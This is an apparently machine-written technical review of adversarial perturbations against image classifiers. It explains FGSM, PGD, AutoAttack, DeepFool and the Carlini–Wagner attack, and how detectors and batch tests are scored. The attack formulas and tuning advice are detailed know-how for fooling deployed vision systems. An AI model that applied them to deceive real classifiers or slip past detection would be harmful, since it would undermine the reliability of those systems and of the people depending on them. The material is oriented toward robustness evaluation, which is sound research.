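# Norm-bounded and optimised adversarial perturbations of images, and how well statistical tests and trained detectors find them

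## Background: adversarial images, perturbation sizes and detection scores

An adversarial image is an image deliberately altered so that a classifier labels it wrongly while a person still sees the original content. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. It can be very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

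Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies these attacks as "evasion" and traces them to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research on attacks against deep image classifiers began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They reported that for every sample, on all the networks they studied, they could find a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

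Attackers have since built perturbations in two main ways. Some set a limit on the perturbation's size and try to cause as much error as possible within it, while others look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute how each pixel value affects the output. A defender who cannot make the classifier immune may settle for detecting perturbed inputs.

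### From pixel values to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which an 8-bit file stores as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness step 1/255, or about 0.004. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for large networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

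The network computes a score, or logit, for each possible class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets scores of 9 for "dog", 7 for "wolf" and 2 for "cat". Softmax turns these into 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%, and the label is "dog".

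The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the dog has a margin of 2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Images with a margin of zero, where the correct class ties with another, form the decision boundary, and every successful attack moves an image across it.

Attackers also need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. They can use the negative of the margin, or cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the dog, it is 0.13. It would be about 0.69 if "dog" and "wolf" tied, and it grows without limit as the probability of "dog" goes to zero.

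### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm reduces the 150,528 numbers of a perturbation δ to a single size. Three norms matter most for what follows:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.

Carlini and Wagner also use ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels and suits attacks that change a few pixels a lot. The same perturbation can be large in one norm and small in another, as three changes to a 224×224 colour image show:

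| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| 1% of the values (1,505) move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.2 | 47 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving one value across its whole range gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm 32 times as large as moving every value by 8/255, but an ℓ2 norm 12 times smaller. An ℓ∞ limit also limits the ℓ2 norm, which cannot exceed 12.2 when every value stays within 8/255 of the original. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar.

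Published perturbation sizes also depend on the scale of the pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives 0.007 as the size of one brightness step, because the network it uses converts pixels to a range other than 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale the same step is 0.004, so a reader who assumes that scale overstates the perturbation by almost a factor of two.

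The distance from an image to the decision boundary also depends on the norm. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the exact distance when the margin is a linear function of the pixel values with weights w. The ℓ2 distance is the margin divided by ‖w‖₂, and the ℓ∞ distance is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. With many classes, there is a pair of weights, and so a boundary, for each rival class. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score, because a class with a lower score can be closer if its score rises faster as the pixels change.

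### The datasets

Most of the measurements use three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and very small pictures. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and pictures twice as wide. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and full-size photographs, which most networks receive as 224×224 crops.

| Dataset | Classes | Usual input | Values per image | ℓ2 norm if every value moves by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
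| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 12,288 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 224×224 | 150,528 | 12.2 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows seven times as much ℓ2 change on ImageNet-1K as on CIFAR-10, and a detector has 49 times as many values to examine, so a detection rate measured on small images is weak evidence about large ones.

Papers that report results on "ImageNet" often use only part of the dataset. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, and their ImageNet figures come from a random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. This is a reasonable way to save computation, and they disclose it. Other papers keep only some of the classes, which changes the task, since a classifier with fewer classes has fewer ways to be wrong.

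### The two attack problems

Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns. A bounded attack has a budget ε and tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

An optimised attack has no budget and tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The subscript p stands for the chosen norm, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, whereas targeted attacks must produce a particular one. Some papers reverse the sign of the loss and write the bounded problem as an equivalent minimisation.

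Bounded and optimised attacks produce different perturbations, which matters for detection. A bounded attack's objective does not reward a smaller perturbation, so the attack usually uses the full size allowed and can push the image far past the decision boundary into a wrong class. An optimised attack stops just past the boundary, as soon as the label changes, so the perturbation is smaller and the classifier is less confident in the wrong label.

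For a single image the two problems are nonetheless closely linked. If the smallest perturbation that causes an error has norm r, a perfect bounded attack with budget ε succeeds when ε is at least r and fails otherwise. Its success rate over a set of images is therefore the share with r ≤ ε, and the median of r is the budget at which it succeeds on half of them. Real attacks are imperfect, so these relations hold only approximately. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) count it as an advantage of optimised attacks that one run gives the classifier's accuracy at every budget.

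The literature often calls the two kinds "constrained" and "optimised". These labels are loose, since both problems have a constraint and attackers solve both by optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe even the simplest one-step bounded attack as a way of solving a constrained optimisation problem. Other names are also inconsistent. Pintor and colleagues call bounded attacks "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the right class.

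Attackers can also convert a bounded attack into an optimised one, or the reverse. Cinà and colleagues ran each bounded attack at a series of budgets, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, and then closed in on the smallest ε that worked. Run this way, some bounded attacks found perturbations as small as those from the best optimised attacks. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) mentions running the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack, normally an optimised attack, at a fixed budget. Readers of a results table therefore need to know an attack's settings to tell which problem it solved.

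"Unconstrained" can also describe attacks that recolour or regenerate an image with no norm limit, which Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) study in *Scooter*. This sense concerns neither problem.

### Scoring a detector

A single-image detector classifies one image as clean or adversarial, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, for instance, compares how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels with the overall size of the pixel values, on the reasoning that a perturbation adds fine-grained noise everywhere.

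A batch test is a two-sample hypothesis test of whether a group of images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. An alarm indicates that the batch as a whole differs from the reference set, but not which images someone altered or whether the difference has an innocent cause, such as a new camera.

The false-positive rate is the share of clean images, or clean batches, the method wrongly flags. In a batch test, the tester fixes this rate in advance, often at 5%, and measures power, the probability that the test flags a batch containing adversarial images. Power rises with the number of images in the batch and the share that are adversarial, so a power figure is hard to interpret without both numbers. The corresponding measure for a single-image detector is the detection rate, the share of adversarial images it flags at a given threshold.

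AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and three adversarial ones score 3, 5 and 6, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible clean-adversarial pairs, and the AUC is 89%. A threshold of 4.5 catches two of the three adversarial images with no false alarms. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all three but flags one of the three clean images. The AUC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

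Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, define a detector as a function that outputs 0 or 1, but they report AUC, as many papers do. Their simplest score measures where an image falls in the internal space of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached an AUC of 94% against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step bounded attack, and 66% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. This gap may come from differences in the size of the perturbations as well as their kind, because the bounded attack had a limit of 8/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack had none.

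### An example classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to show why tiny changes can matter. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that makes the score worse, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by ε × m × n. This change grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

The example classifier has two classes and takes a 224×224 colour image. Of its 150,528 weights, 1,505 have size 1 and the other 149,023 have size 0.1, with positive and negative signs mixed. One clean image has a margin of 50. After a perturbation δ its margin is

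50 + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, with n = 150,528,

and the classifier errs once this falls below zero. The arithmetic ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values.

Two sums over the weights determine what an attacker can do. The absolute values sum to ‖w‖₁ = 1,505 + 14,902.3 = 16,407.3. The squares sum to 1,505 + 1,490.23 = 2,995.23, so ‖w‖₂ ≈ 54.7. The strong 1% of the weights contribute half of the sum of squares but only 9% of the sum of absolute values, so their importance to an attacker depends on which norm limits the perturbation.

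Random noise has almost no effect on this classifier. If each value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel. The average change in the margin is zero, and the standard deviation is 8/255 × 54.7, or about 1.7. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 50, or about 29 standard deviations. A perturbation within the same 8/255 limit can reach it only if its signs tend to be opposite to those of the weights.

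## Making norm-bounded perturbations

An attacker who knows the weights of the example classifier can compute exactly the most damaging perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit. The margin changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and the limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose each one independently. Each term is lowest when δᵢ = −ε × sign(wᵢ), where the sign is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The margin then falls by ε‖w‖₁.

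With ε = 4/255, the margin falls by 4/255 × 16,407.3 ≈ 257, from 50 to about −207. All 150,528 values change by 4/255, so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel value, but it has a gradient. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL(x, y), is a list of 150,528 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. One backward pass through the network computes them all. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues puts the gradient where the linear model had its weights:

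x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Software then clips the result to the valid range of 0 to 1. The formula uses a linear approximation of the loss around x, which gives the exact optimum for a two-class linear model and an approximate one for a network.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step for a linear model follows the gradient itself and not its sign. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give this version as the fast gradient method:

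x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂.

On the example classifier the two steps produce very different patterns, even when their ℓ2 norms are equal:

| Perturbation | Change where the weight is 1 | Change where the weight is 0.1 | ℓ2 norm | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 | about 50 |
| Sign step, strong 1% of values only | 4/255 | 0 | 0.6 | 26 |
| Sign step, all values | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 | −207 |
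| ℓ2 step | 28/255 | 2.8/255 | 6.1 | −283 |

Most of the effect of the full sign step comes from the weak weights, and an attacker who changes only the 1% of values with the strongest weights by 4/255 fails.

On a linear model, a larger perturbation in the same direction always does more damage, but FGSM is less reliable on real networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested it against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their smallest budget, 2 brightness steps, halved the classifier's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32 brightness steps hardly lowered it further.

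Many networks divide the space of images into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, and more per unit of length than lines in random directions do. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the network is linear around the image. The example classifier therefore shows how the attack works, but its margins don't indicate how large the effect is on a real network.

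### Iterated attacks

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps every value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. They set α to one brightness step. With ε counted in brightness steps, they ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, which is 5 for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough for a value to reach its limit.

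Other papers call the attack I-FGSM and often set α to ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. Each pixel value then changes by at most ε in total, so the attack needs no clipping to stay within that limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry and colleagues, adds a random start. The attacker picks a random point x₀ within the budget and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

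where Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed region with the nearest one inside it. In ℓ∞ this is the same clipping as in BIM. In ℓ2 the attacker steps along the normalised gradient, and the projection shrinks a perturbation of norm r > ε by the factor ε/r.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST (small handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For a given image, the final losses were similar, but the final images were far apart, and the angles between their perturbations were close to 90°. PGD can therefore turn one clean image into many adversarial images with about the same loss, so a detector cannot rely on recognising a fixed pattern.

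The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, smooths the direction by accumulating gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction the attack keeps, and with μ = 0 it is I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the sum.

Momentum mainly helps attackers who cannot see the network they want to fool. Dong and colleagues made adversarial images using Inception v3 and then tested them on Inception v4. FGSM images fooled Inception v3 72% of the time and Inception v4 28% of the time. The rates were 100% and 23% for I-FGSM, and 100% and 49% for MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM.

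### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the attacker several settings to choose, and a poor choice makes a classifier appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame mainly the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

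- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses a different loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB is itself a minimum-norm attack, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. AutoAttack aims it at nine classes too.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches, keeps a change if the scores move the right way, and may query the classifier 5,000 times.

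APGD sets its step size automatically, starting at 2ε, which is large enough to move a pixel value from one limit to the other. A 100-iteration run has checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Each update combines 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one.

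Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components, and in all but one case it left a lower accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported. One was an ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with 63.4% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 4/255, on 1,000 images, these accuracies remained:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 31.0% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 27.7% |
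| FAB | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% |
| All four together | 27.6% |

The name "AutoAttack" does not fully describe the images used in a detection test. A set can mix bounded perturbations with minimum-norm ones from FAB. If the network is undefended and the software keeps the first successful perturbation of each image, the set can also come almost entirely from APGD-CE. A tester should record which component made each image.

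### Choosing the settings

The norm and ε define the attack problem, and common values of ε differ by dataset. For ℓ∞ attacks, Croce and Hein used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For ℓ2 attacks, they used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The other settings affect how well the attack solves the problem and can also change the perturbation's pattern.

*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives the defaults for PGD as 40 iterations and a step size of 0.01. Mądry and colleagues used the same values on MNIST with a budget (ε) of 0.3, so each step was a thirtieth of the budget. Using these defaults on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 makes the search much coarser, because each step is almost two-thirds of the budget and four steps can move a pixel value from one limit to the other.

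More iterations do not always make an attack stronger. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss under PGD levelled off after a few iterations, except with very small steps, which did no better in the end. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 models. Many of the exceptions were defences that distort gradients, against which a very large step worked best.

A random start can land in a poor region, so attackers often run PGD from several starts and keep the best result. Against Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, 40 iterations from one start left 93.2% accuracy, and 20 restarts lowered this to 90.4%. This modest gain is consistent with the closely grouped losses from different starts.

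**Loss.** Cross-entropy works badly when the classifier is very confident. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i,

where z stands for the scores and p for the probabilities. If the correct class has a probability near 1, every term is multiplied by nearly zero. Take the dog photograph with scores of 9, 7 and 2. The factor 1 − p_y is about 0.12, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiply all three scores by 100 and the label stays the same, but the factor shrinks to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

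Croce and Hein instead propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the dog, it is −2/7 with either set of scores. The negative margin alone, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the factor 1 − p_y but still depends on the scale of the scores.

Recent work combines the losses. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, start APGD with cross-entropy and then switch to DLR. Against a robust Tiny-ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they measured:

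| Attack | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy only | 37.4% | 648 s |
| APGD, DLR only | 32.5% | 647 s |
| APGD, cross-entropy then DLR | 31.4% | 648 s |
| Targeted APGD | 31.3% | 3,294 s |

Reversing the order gave 36.5%, so the benefit comes from starting with cross-entropy, not simply from using two losses. The experiments did not include ImageNet-1K, but the saving would matter most there, because targeted attacks on a large network take a lot of computation.

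An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also used a targeted attack, which takes steps that lower the loss for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Targeted attacks can also make an untargeted attack stronger, and AutoAttack does this by running several of them and keeping any success.

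### Dense patterns and overshoot

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes this as a way of scaling the gradient, and as the only difference between FGSM or I-FGSM and an ordinary gradient method. A pixel value with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one, so one FGSM step changes nearly every value by exactly ε. Where neighbouring gradient entries have opposite signs, neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, and the perturbation looks like fine noise over the whole picture.

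Stronger attacks also tend to change pixels by the maximum allowed. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations are usually +ε or −ε everywhere, except at pixels too close to black or white to change that much. Their own attack also changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, but its perturbations lack the noise-like texture because it starts with vertical stripes and then alters whole squares.

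Iteration makes the perturbation smaller where the gradient's sign changes between steps. With BIM at ε = 4/255 and five iterations of 1/255, a pixel value that moves up four times and down once ends 3/255 above the original, while one that moves up three times and down twice ends 1/255 above. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterated perturbations were much finer than FGSM's and left the image's content intact at larger values of ε. Momentum should partly undo this effect, since a steadier direction means fewer reversals.

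An ℓ2 limit also makes the pattern less uniform. It doesn't cap each value separately, so the attack can concentrate its changes where the gradient is large. In the example classifier, the ℓ2 step changes 99% of the values by less than 3/255 and the rest by 28/255. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe real ℓ2 perturbations that likewise change some pixels a lot and many others very little. A detector tuned to uniform noise may do worse on these perturbations, even though they are still bounded.

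Bounded attacks overshoot the decision boundary because the loss keeps rising after the label changes. The example classifier's margin reaches zero at ε = 50/16,407.3, or about 0.8/255, so at ε = 4/255 about four-fifths of the movement happens after the image has entered the wrong class. Iterated sign steps do not shrink at the boundary because they ignore the gradient's size.

Measured confidences are consistent with this. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with FGSM at ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the confidence scores of such images resemble those of easy clean images.

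Density and overshoot can occur separately, however. Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget from the start but stops as soon as the label changes, so its images can be dense without lying deep in the wrong class. Lin and colleagues also stop each attack at the first success. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last image they computed, which may not be the best. Two sets of PGD images with the same ε can therefore overshoot by different amounts because one program stopped early.

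### When an attack fails

An attack can fail even when an adversarial image exists within the budget, for example because gradients vanish. Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on a defended CIFAR-10 network and found that almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every label unchanged, made the attack far more effective. On another CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.5% under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. Researchers call such effects gradient masking, because the network is still vulnerable but its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial images.

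Other attacks stall even though their gradients are usable. Lin and colleagues tracked targeted attacks that used the CW loss, which lowers the score of only one non-target class at a time, the highest-scoring one. Sometimes two classes alternated as the highest-scoring, and the target never overtook both. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, 226 of 512 images had some perturbation budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. Their replacement loss lowers the score of every class that scores above the target. They also point out that the gradient is computed without accounting for the projection, so its steps can keep moving towards images that the projection then pulls back.

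Some results suggest that a test is unreliable. Square Attack uses less information than PGD and should not normally beat it, so if it does, the gradients may be misleading. It is also a bad sign if multiplying or dividing all the scores by a constant changes the success rate. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. If accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is broken. Agreement between several versions of PGD is only weak evidence that the test is reliable, because similar attacks tend to fail together, according to *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*.

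The failed images can mislead a detection test. If the gradient is zero everywhere, FGSM returns the clean image unchanged, while PGD returns the clean image plus the random noise it started from. A detector that flags the PGD image has detected only that noise. Rounding can also make a successful attack fail. Lin and colleagues noticed that some PGD images stopped working once they rounded the pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so they tested a rounded copy at every iteration and counted only the successes that survived rounding.

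## Making optimised perturbations

On the example classifier, a bounded ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 keeps moving the image after it has crossed into the wrong class, and about four-fifths of the movement comes after that point. An optimised attack is designed to stop at the crossing. The smallest perturbation that reaches it can be calculated with a formula for a linear model, but attackers have to search for it when the model is a deep network.

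### The nearest error of a linear classifier

To bring the example classifier's margin from 50 to zero, the attacker needs the sum w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ to reach −50. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the sum cannot exceed ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≥ 50 / ‖w‖₂ = 50 / 54.7 ≈ 0.91.

Equality requires δ to be a multiple of the weights, which leaves a single solution:

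δ = −(50 / ‖w‖₂²) · w ≈ −0.0167 · w.

The strong inputs change by about 4.3 brightness steps and the weak ones by 0.43. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the attack geometrically as projecting the image onto the boundary, since the shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle.

Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other norms. The smallest ℓ∞ change is 50/‖w‖₁, and the smallest ℓ1 change is 50 divided by the largest weight, which is 1.

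| Norm minimised | Change on strong inputs | Change on weak inputs | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.78 steps | 0.78 steps | 1.18 | 459 |
| ℓ2 | 4.3 steps | 0.43 steps | 0.91 | 274 |
| ℓ1 (one of many solutions) | 8.5 steps | 0 | 1.29 | 50 |

All three perturbations reduce the margin to exactly zero, and an attacker adds a tiny amount more to cross the decision boundary. The ℓ1 solution is not unique, because the attacker can divide a total change of 50 among the strong inputs in any way, for example by moving 50 of them across their whole range or all 1,505 by 8.5 steps each.

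The ℓ2 solution changes each input in proportion to its weight in the classifier. The bounded ℓ2 step of norm 6.1 has the same pattern and is 6.7 times as long. On a linear model, therefore, the norm determines the pattern of the perturbation, and the choice between a bounded and an optimised attack determines only its length. An experiment that compares FGSM with an ℓ2 optimised attack changes both the norm and the type of attack.

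### The L-BFGS attack

The attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* is an optimised one. It looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that gives the image a chosen wrong label l. This condition is awkward for an optimiser, because a label changes abruptly and provides no slope to follow. The attack therefore replaces it with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) over r, subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1.

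The loss, usually cross-entropy, falls as the network becomes more confident in l. L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, solves the problem for one value of c while keeping pixel values within the allowed range. A larger c gives a smaller perturbation but makes it more likely to fail, so the attacker tries several values and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The original paper describes a search for the smallest c that works, which looks like a slip, since c multiplies the size term. Carlini and Wagner instead describe a search for the c that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

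This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex. Neural network losses are not convex, so it finds only an approximation, but the perturbation is still very small. One MNIST network misclassified every training image when the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel, while random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3%.

The attack's main weakness is that it is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, and they did not run the attack on ImageNet.

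### DeepFool

DeepFool replaces the repeated optimisation with the linear formula. At the current image, it treats the network as linear and goes through these steps:

1. For each rival class k, compute how far its score lies below that of the original class, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Divide the gap by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient, which gives the estimated distance to that class's boundary.
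3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries by the shortest path.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

Suppose the dog photograph's score for "dog" is 2 points above its score for "wolf" and 7 points above its score for "cat", and the gradients of these gaps have norms of 4 and 20. The estimated distances are 2/4 = 0.5 for "wolf" and 7/20 = 0.35 for "cat", so DeepFool steps towards "cat", even though "wolf" has the higher score.

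With two classes, DeepFool's search is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The search can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across it. An ℓ∞ version measures the gradient with the ℓ1 norm and steps along the gradient's sign.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS, and produced slightly smaller perturbations. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

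That 25-fold gap overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so it changed most images more than necessary. FGSM is also an ℓ∞ attack, but the comparison measured perturbations in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times smaller than FGSM's.

DeepFool is also greedy. At each step it moves toward the boundary that appears nearest, and it does not backtrack to search for a closer crossing, so its perturbation is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

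### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and examined each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ).

Here t is the target class and z is the scores. With κ = 0, the function f is positive while another class scores higher than the target and zero once the target has the highest score. The untargeted version replaces the difference between the scores with the margin. The constant c now multiplies the error term instead of the size of the perturbation, so the attacker wants the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

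Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the error term f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, did worst, and the quality of its results differed from the best by a factor of three. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image but 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where it puts too much weight on reaching the target label and too little on keeping the perturbation small. Scores vary almost linearly between the two images, so a version of f based on them can use one value of c for the whole search.

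**Valid pixels.** The attack has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step disrupts optimisers with momentum, because it moves the image without the optimiser's knowledge. Clipping inside the objective can leave a value stuck above 1, where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

and optimise v, which can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. With v = 0 it is 0.5, and with v = 2 it is 0.98. This variable is not essential to the attack's strength. With the best error term on MNIST and randomly chosen targets, the average ℓ2 norm was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with ordinary clipping.

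For the example classifier with κ = 0, calculus gives the value of c at which the attack reaches the decision boundary. When c is below that value, the objective is smallest at δ = −(c/2) · w, which leaves a margin of 50 − (c/2) × 2,995. At c = 0.02 the margin is still 20, so the attack fails. The margin reaches zero at c ≈ 0.033. Increasing c further doesn't change the result, because f is already at its minimum and a larger perturbation would only add to the size term.

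On a real network, a larger c does matter because it makes the early steps greedy. On MNIST, attacks rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. They always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. The experiments comparing error terms used 20 rounds of binary search over c, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, for a total of 200,000 steps per image. Far fewer are usually enough, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its best result in 1,000 steps.

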